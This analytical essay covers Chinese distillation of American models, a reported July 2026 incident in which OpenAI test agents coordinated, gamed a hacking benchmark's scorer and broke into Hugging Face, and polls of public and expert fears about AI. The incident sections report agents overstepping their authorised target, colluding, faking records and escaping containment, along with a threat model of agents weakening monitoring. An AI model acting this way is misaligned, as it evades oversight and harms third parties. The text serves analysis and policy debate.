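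The charge of hypocrisy got the most attention. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", though his own company had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security answers that American courts can hold American labs responsible, and that the government's interest in national security doesn't depend on whether the labs have behaved well. Both points are right, but they don't make the case for government action, which has to rest on whether copied models are dangerous. The hypocrisy makes Anthropic less sympathetic but has no bearing on that question.

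### Safeguards and military use

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. It argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep those safeguards, because training only on useful answers gives it few examples of refusals. If the distilled model's owner then publishes its weights, anyone can use it. According to ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that distillers can also "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they make.

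Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can erode a model's safety training, but there is little public evidence of how much this has mattered in the Chinese cases. Sokhansanj wants a government institute to test whether distillation adds to dangerous abilities, whether safeguards survive it, and whether people could already get the same help from models that anyone can download. The size of the danger depends on the answers, and nobody has published them for the accused labs. A lab could also add its own safeguards to a distilled model. Anthropic says DeepSeek was using Claude to write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which would be a political restriction rather than the kind of safeguard Anthropic had in mind.

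The evidence of military use is better. Just Security reports that the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, found dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Another study, of nearly 3,000 of the army's AI contracts, found regular routes from commercial labs to military users. These contracts show that the army wants DeepSeek's models, but they don't show that it gained anything from Claude. Of the three labs in Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges. To show that American models had strengthened the Chinese army, someone would have to trace a particular ability from Claude or GPT into a system the army uses, and no public source does this.

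### Stolen weights and the fear of capture

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, as happens in *AI 2027*. The September warning describes copying models through their answers, and Sokhansanj stresses that distillers do not break into a lab's systems.

Public silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The owner may not notice that someone has copied a file, a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect its business, and a government might keep quiet to protect its sources. The specialists interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* thought the labs' security was poor enough for a capable state to get in. These are reasonable grounds to worry about stolen weights, but the distillation campaigns add only a little to them. The campaigns show that Chinese companies want the capabilities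 of American models and will deceive American companies to get them, but not that anyone can get into a guarded data centre.

Distillation is a mild form of capture. Kratsios concedes in his memo, quoted in Asia Times, that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The original owner loses some of its lead and some customers but keeps the model. According to Lambert, the investor Kevin Xu suggests that labs that depend on distillation may never learn what they would need to take the lead. Both points count against the more dramatic fear that a rival could overtake everyone by copying, whatever China's aims are.

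Securing a model's weights, the usual defense against a rival seizing it, also doesn't prevent distillation, because distillers need only the answers that the lab sells. A lab can stop them completely only by keeping its best models from the public, which would give only a few people inside the company access to them.

### Did the word "attack" matter?

OpenAI complained in February of free-riding, a grievance about competition, while Anthropic used the national security language of "distillation attacks". Anthropic did not invent this language, and security specialists also speak of "model extraction attacks", as Uren (2026) notes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, but it spread quickly after February. In April, more than a year after R1's release, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, described the model in testimony to Congress as the product of the first highly publicised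 distillation attack. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and allow sanctions on the companies on it.

Lambert calls the term horrible. He wants to call the false accounts and the tricks for extracting hidden reasoning "jailbreaking" or "abuse", so that lawmakers don't start seeing an ordinary research method as a crime. He fears that badly drafted rules would cut American universities and small companies off from the open Chinese models they rely on. There are signs that this worry is justified. Zhou describes a Senate proposal that would bar the Pentagon from using certain Chinese models and any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. China objects to the term too. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026)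 reports that the ministry complained that an industry-wide practice was being smeared as an attack.

The word probably influenced the government's choice of response. Officials borrowed methods they use against hackers, such as sharing warnings between companies and publishing a list of culprits. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, whose author favours sanctions, describes the plans as a defensive framework familiar from cybersecurity. A complaint about free-riding might have led to a lawsuit over terms of service instead. But Anthropic published the word together with its figures, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed to the reaction. Washington was also restricting China's access to chips long before anyone in Congress talked about distillation.

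The word has not yet led to the punishments its critics feared. By mid-October the government had put no company on its trade blacklist for distillation, and Sacks suggested that the labs' own defences might make quick government action less necessary. Chinese labs now worry most about a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* had urged the White House to connect distillation with access to chips, so the accusation may have contributed to the rule. But the rule closes a gap in the existing chip controls that officials would have had reason to close even without distillation.

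## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, with little human direction. The damage was limited, but the fear of AI acting outside its owner's control had come true. By contrast, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights.

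The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks based on flaws in real software. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, which proves that it has broken in. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards that keep its public models from hacking. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

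### What the agents did

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

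The agents soon worked out a cheat that produced the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they started several large projects to fool the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents with little time left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing.

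The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. On 11 July the agents got into its servers, and about 700 eventually took part. METR classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work, and many in both. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent.

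That finding changed the explanation for the break-in. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and had broken in to get the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, still lists looking up solutions as a main reason, but adds that many agents kept attacking days after they had the correct flag. They gained nothing by continuing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag and would have passed them with the flags they already had.

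Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, and that it had found no effect on other customers' models or data.

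METR's figures for scale are more reliable than its figures for motive. The figures for scale come largely from the agents' own message log. For motive, the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, as they had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed the questions with METR beforehand, and could remove confidential details. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's transport safety board gets after a crash.

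### How much it resembled an uprising

Parts of the event resemble *Colossus*, in which two computers find each other and develop a language their makers can't follow. OpenAI's agents had no permission to talk to each other, but they expressed excitement at finding other agents and wrote to them in a shorthand that METR struggled to interpret. Some called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". The agents also went far beyond the test, and many recognised this. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server.

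METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 percent of them joined the attack. Some refused, including one that called the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

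The uprising story fits the agents' motives much less well. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports an agent that sought power over people. As far as the agents' written reasoning shows, they were trying to pass a test or help other agents pass it. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, but these were small trials of a method for deceiving the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive humans. Unlike Skynet, the agents did not struggle to survive. Several agreed to experiments that would end their own runs, and in one message an agent asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working and then waited.

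Hawking's warning about competence without malice describes these agents better than any film does. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared computers, which would help with almost any task. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected whatever might be useful to the group.

This comparison relies on the agents' written reasoning to show their motives. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its motives accurately. An agent that wanted to mislead its owners might not write that down. However, these agents wrote openly about stealing credentials and cheating, which makes it less likely that they were hiding a larger plan.

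Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more worried. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. From there they might recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. She also fears that later agents will cover their tracks, so there may not be another warning this clear.

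Her percentage is a personal impression, not a measurement on a defined scale, and the remaining steps towards a takeover may be harder than those already taken. The agents would need a lasting reason to hide from people, and the takeover she describes also requires governments and armies to depend on the compromised systems. Still, much of her case concerns ability rather than intent. Before July, it was reasonable to doubt that a thousand separate agents could organise themselves for days without anyone noticing.

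### Warning shot, rogue AI or bad engineering

OpenAI first described the event as a computer security problem, an "unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later it called the event a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, saying that capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had ordered. The second description is closer to the fear that AI will escape control. It also spreads the responsibility, because it presents the event as a warning about AI in general as well as about one company's mistakes.

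News reports described the break-in in terms of more familiar stories. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used the word "rogue", as many headlines did. *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* (Hawkins, 2026) called the victim a rival, which suggests a fight between companies. But Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, and nothing METR found suggests that commercial rivalry motivated the agents. The developer Simon Willison called the incident "science fiction that happened" (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*), though the plot he summarised was about a model cheating on a test.

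Sceptics thought the incident was being overdramatised. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward as saying of the model, "It's not gone rogue." He said OpenAI had asked it to do something and it had cheated. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought OpenAI should have isolated the test entirely. Stephen Casper of Harvard said it appeared to be neither well contained nor well monitored. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counted about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents and wrote that these "do not make a rogue AI".

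OpenAI's own findings give the sceptics a good deal of support. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know this. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company cleared the message board, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt the board two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports other signals that OpenAI missed. OpenAI already had a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In later trials, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor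 of more than 100 when OpenAI gave it the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT.

Bad engineering explains why the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them tried. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that the agent was rogue in the sense that it did something clearly unintended, though it had not developed malicious goals. He also rejected the claim that it had simply followed orders, because hacking another company was obviously not an acceptable way to finish the task.

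The cheating did not surprise people who study AI safety, who call it reward hacking. OpenAI's report illustrates it with a game-playing program from about a decade ago that circled to collect points instead of finishing a boat race. The scale did surprise Cotra, who had expected a few agents to break out independently. She was wrong about how many agents there were, how much they communicated, what their goal was, how willing they were to make sacrifices for each other and whether they would try to alter records. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into real organisations' systems during tests. Those cases were smaller, but they make it hard to blame the problem on carelessness at OpenAI alone.

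### Pauses, new rules and a lawsuit

OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. The company's reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI published the phrase "warning shot" eight days after the announcement, so the phrase can't have caused the pause, but the same worry about losing control lay behind both.

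Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's argument that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping. The incident was also part of the background to the September dispute over slowing AI down.

In a second escape, on 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused for the second time, and didn't train or evaluate its most capable models until 1 October. This decision hardly depended on how people described the July attack, because the new controls had failed.

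During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI also withheld a new model that had not met its safety standards. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how groups of AI agents behave, said the attack on Hugging Face showed why failures in large groups of agents were no longer a theoretical concern. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and wanted governments to lead regulation.

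OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats escape as a danger that engineers can reduce. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the system must then halt the model's output within 35 seconds. With these measures OpenAI accepts the sceptics' diagnosis, since Saxe had suggested in July that the tests be disconnected. OpenAI also assumes that a model may try to get out, a possibility the sceptics played down.

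California's lawsuit attributes the attack to bad engineering and also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. Bonta wants a court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

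OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company for a challenge that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His reply repeats the warning-shot description, this time as a legal defence. It is a fair point about how models behave, but a weaker answer to the charges that OpenAI missed its own warnings and misled the public. The lawsuit's allegations remain unproven.

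On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The investigations would start from the companies' own disclosures that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because of an exemption for research.

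The fear of escape has also spread inside the labs. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that internal models could be released safely. It added that both companies had models much more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The July attack supports this, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

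### Does alarm sell AI?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies frighten people on purpose. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors, customers and generals. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* page on the August pause links to an article headlined "Real worry or marketing?" about a similar disclosure by Anthropic. Both companies were heading for stock market listings that summer, so each had a reason to appear ahead.

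OpenAI's first statement on the attack somewhat supports this suspicion. It described the models' hacking abilities as "state-of-the-art" and ended by encouraging security teams to apply for access to the models. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, also noted that in September, while Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with staff, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by slowing its research. The shortage came from heavy use of Astra, so the alarm had evidently not driven customers away.

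Hugging Face disclosed the attack first and METR confirmed its scale, so OpenAI did not invent it to attract attention. If the complaint is right about the 80 incidents, OpenAI kept about two-thirds of them from the public, which a company using fear to market its product would have little reason to do. Such a company would also prefer a danger that lay in the future or came from somebody else. This attack exposed OpenAI's missed warnings and gave California much of its case.

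OpenAI incurred real costs, though outsiders can't calculate the total. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. It also delayed research, moved staff to safety work and held back its largest training run. It now faces legal costs and possible penalties in California, and perhaps in Europe. Most of these figures and reports of delays come from OpenAI itself, and the sacrifice was limited, since the company launched Astra within weeks of the August pause. Even so, the steps were expensive enough to suggest that OpenAI believed its own warning.

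The evidence from July suggests that OpenAI was sincerely alarmed and also used the incident to promote its security products. Its description of the incident was probably more useful for sharing the blame than for winning customers. Bonta's lawsuit may now discourage such candour, because the complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. METR also worried that its investigation could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledged that this fear had influenced its decisions about editing and redaction, but stood by its conclusions.

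## What the public and experts say they fear most

*Scary Robots* (Cave and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the British public about all eight hopes and fears in Cave and Dihal's scheme. The 1,078 respondents came from a market research panel run for the BBC, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. In the media or in conversation, 44 percent had come across the idea of uprising and 30 percent the idea of dominance. The best-known idea, familiar to 55 percent, was that people would rely too much on machines and lose their jobs to them.

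Respondents rated their feelings about each idea on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited. For uprising, 45 percent chose the concerned end and 7 percent the excited end. Dominance is a hope in Cave and Dihal's scheme, but 34 percent were concerned about it and only 17 percent excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that powerful new weapons worry people whichever country owns them, and that some respondents may not have thought of the armed forces as theirs. Respondents also thought dominance more likely to come true than uprising (42 percent against 30).

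These results depend on narrow wording. The dominance statement was "AI might help strengthen our military power because it could provide smarter weapons", which leaves out companies, police forces and economic power. The uprising statement was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention machines disobeying anyone. No question covered capture, so the survey can't show whether people would worry more about a rival taking an AI or about the AI escaping.

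The survey contains only weak clues about where the fears came from. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, 25 percent of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction and only two named *The Terminator*. This doesn't rule out Hollywood's influence, because a film can shape someone's feelings without coming up in a definition. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to know the uprising idea, which surprised the researchers because tabloid newspapers so often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator.

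About 62 percent of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. One asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Slovic's work on nuclear power suggests that this feeling may add to the dread.

### People with AI, or AI by itself

By September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the dispute over a slowdown, pollsters were asking Americans about these dangers more directly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

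Someone who chose the first answer might have been thinking of a terrorist, the Chinese army, the American president or the head of an AI company. The result therefore shows that more Americans fear misuse than escape, but not whether they fear a rival more than the people who already control AI. Many people clearly fear both misuse and escape, because in the same poll 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

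Polls suggest that Americans are deeply suspicious of AI companies. Quinnipiac University found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, and 78 percent thought AI companies wanted to give themselves more power. Believing this is very different from expecting a coup, and many people would probably say the same of oil companies or banks. But the results do suggest that many people who hear warnings about concentrated power are already inclined to believe them.

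Most people do not dismiss AI companies' warnings, despite distrust of the companies. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which only 26 percent thought AI leaders talked about the danger to humanity as a marketing stunt. An executive who admits that the product might kill people can seem believable even to people who otherwise distrust the executive.

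A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC comes closest to comparing fear of escape with fear of a rival. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to competing with China, but most people in both parties wanted human control.

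This is awkward for politicians who treat the race with China as the public's main concern about AI. However, respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them. Human control is also easy to support when the question mentions no drawback. Other polls did mention slower progress as a drawback. Quinnipiac University found 86 percent in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later. But neither question included Trump's argument that the United States would lose to China, which might change people's answers.

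Two people who spoke to the Associated Press about the poll show how such views form. Stephanie Stewart, a schoolteacher in Utah, rejected the race as a reason to hurry, objecting to the attitude that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it, so the film gave him, at least, a picture of the danger.

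### How many people expect extinction

Poll results on whether AI could wipe out humanity vary widely, largely because the questions differ. The lowest figure for 2026 comes from The Argument, an American magazine, which polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents the results. The polling company YouGov has asked about the end of the human race since 2023, and MarketingProfs reports its figures for late 2024. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI.

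| Poll | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 (from Landymore) | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least moderate |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |
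| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, late 2024 (from MarketingProfs) | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |

Part of the range comes from the word "concerned". Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be very concerned about it because it would be so terrible, while someone else might say "not concerned" to mean that it won't happen. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "likely". The order of the questions may matter too. In its 2023 poll, YouGov had just asked people about pausing AI development, in a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". However, a second poll with a modified question gave almost the same result.

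Asking for a number avoids some of these problems. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent, but half of respondents said around 15 percent or higher. Headlines about what "the public" believes hide that division. The Politico poll also found divided opinions, with 17 percent almost certain that AI could destroy humanity and 22 percent seeing a very small risk or none.

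Only 6 percent of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two, and this group made up a quarter of all voters polled. Jain's headline that they "don't care" goes too far. An issue ranked third can still matter to a voter, and people may rank an issue low because they think politicians can do nothing about it, like the British respondents who felt they had no influence. Some people who tick "likely" may also not believe it in the way they believe that their rent will go up.

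For a government, this may matter more than the 73 percent, because a president can ignore a fear that most voters share if few of them will vote on it. But The Argument's poll took place before the July break-in, so it can't show whether AI has since become a more important issue.

### Opinion before and after July 2026

Polls that repeat the same question should show whether the break-in and the September warnings changed public opinion, but Our World in Data points out that most surveys of attitudes to AI are done only once. Quinnipiac's polls are among the few that come close to repeating a question. In March, 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53 percent. The increase therefore came before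 July, and the small fall afterwards is within the usual error of such polls.

Opinion about the pace of AI doesn't show a clear jump either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view in the AP-NORC poll in September. Earlier in the year, the figure was 60 percent among registered voters in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent among adults in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71 percent in an early May poll that YouGov (2026) cites.

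These figures are hard to compare because Pew and AP-NORC use different samples and questions. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75 percent said too quickly, well above AP-NORC's September figure, but the gap is not evidence that Americans had become less worried. The polls show only that a majority already thought AI was moving too fast months before the agents broke out.

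There is some evidence that concern is rising. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a poll of 18–21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This need not contradict Quinnipiac, whose repeated question measures what people expect from AI in their daily lives. News about agents breaking into a company's servers could easily make people think that AI is dangerous without changing those expectations.

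Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans were confident in August that AI would act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024. But over that period confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may explain both changes. If so, party loyalty may affect people's views of AI more than any story about machines does.

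The longest series here comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent the following summer. It has barely changed since, and was again 52 percent in late June 2026, about two weeks before the agents began leaving each other messages. In the months when concern rose, ChatGPT became popular and hundreds of experts publicly warned of extinction. People may have reacted to the product, the warnings or both, and a yearly poll cannot show which.

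The same difficulty applies to 2026, when even more happened between polls. In the six months between Quinnipiac's two surveys, the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, the heads of leading labs asked for a slowdown and a midterm election campaign began. Americans were also growing more worried about work. Pew Research Center found that the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favourable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who had grown more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs, among other things.

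Any of these could have moved opinion, and some could have cancelled out others. To isolate the effect of the July break-in, a researcher would need a comparison group of similar Americans who had not heard about it. Polls can't supply such a group, but randomised experiments can create one on a small scale.

### Why people who fear AI may support military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people who think AI is dangerous were more supportive of its use in weapons, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted before the survey. They surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

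Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system had the least support in every country, though its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. People accepted the other uses fairly readily, so the public is less horrified by military AI than it is commonly portrayed to be.

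To measure fear of AI, Jungherr and colleagues asked about job losses, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. Among people who were alike in their other measured views, each extra point on this risk scale went with slightly more support for military AI, 0.10 points on average. Support rose more with each extra point for seeing benefits in AI (0.45 points) and for general willingness to use military force (0.17 points). The link with fear was slightly stronger for the fully autonomous weapon than for the six uses combined, the reverse of what one would expect if people feared AI escaping control.

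Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations, and say that a survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish between them. One is the security dilemma, which here is the race narrative applied to individual voters. People may think that AI is dangerous but that their own army needs it because other countries are already building weapons with it.

Some of their other results count against this explanation. People with little faith in international rules were less keen on military AI, whereas fear of rivals should have made them keener. Distrust of China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries, even the United States and Taiwan. The relation between fear and support was also fairly similar everywhere, although Taiwan and Finland face a much more direct threat than Spain does. People who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland,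 which does favour the explanation. But none of the four risk questions mentioned a foreign rival, so they don't measure the fear that the explanation depends on. A better test would check whether worry about AI goes with support mainly among people who distrust a particular rival.

The other explanation is that people who see great risks in AI think it is powerful. They may expect it to do a lot of good and a lot of harm, and think that such a powerful technology would be useful to an army. This fits the finding that belief in AI's benefits and belief in its risks were both associated with support. It fits less well with the affect heuristic, by which people who see more risk in AI should want less of it.

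Another possible explanation is that some people give high scores to almost any statement in a questionnaire. That habit would explain why support for military AI was linked with belief in its benefits, belief in its risks and faith in international rules. It would also explain why people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were slightly more supportive of the non-lethal uses. But it can't explain why the same people were clearly less supportive of the fully autonomous weapon.

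On this evidence, people's view of AI as powerful seems a more plausible explanation than the security dilemma, though their habits in answering questionnaires also seem to contribute. Whichever explanation is right, a campaign that makes people more afraid of AI will not necessarily make them want less of it in the armed forces. People who hear how powerful AI may become can conclude that their own side needs it.

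### What AI experts fear

AI researchers also seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86 percent said false information, including deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. The share was 73 percent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and the same for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly aroused less concern than any of these.

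That order matches Quinnipiac's result of 52 percent to 33, although the researchers rated each danger separately and answered almost three years earlier. Both groups may be putting familiar dangers ahead of unfamiliar ones. Rulers already use AI for surveillance, but in 2023 nobody had seen a thousand agents organise an attack. The ranking could now be out of date, because people had no such example of loss of control until the July break-in.

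Experts' answers depend on wording too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman also found among forecasters.

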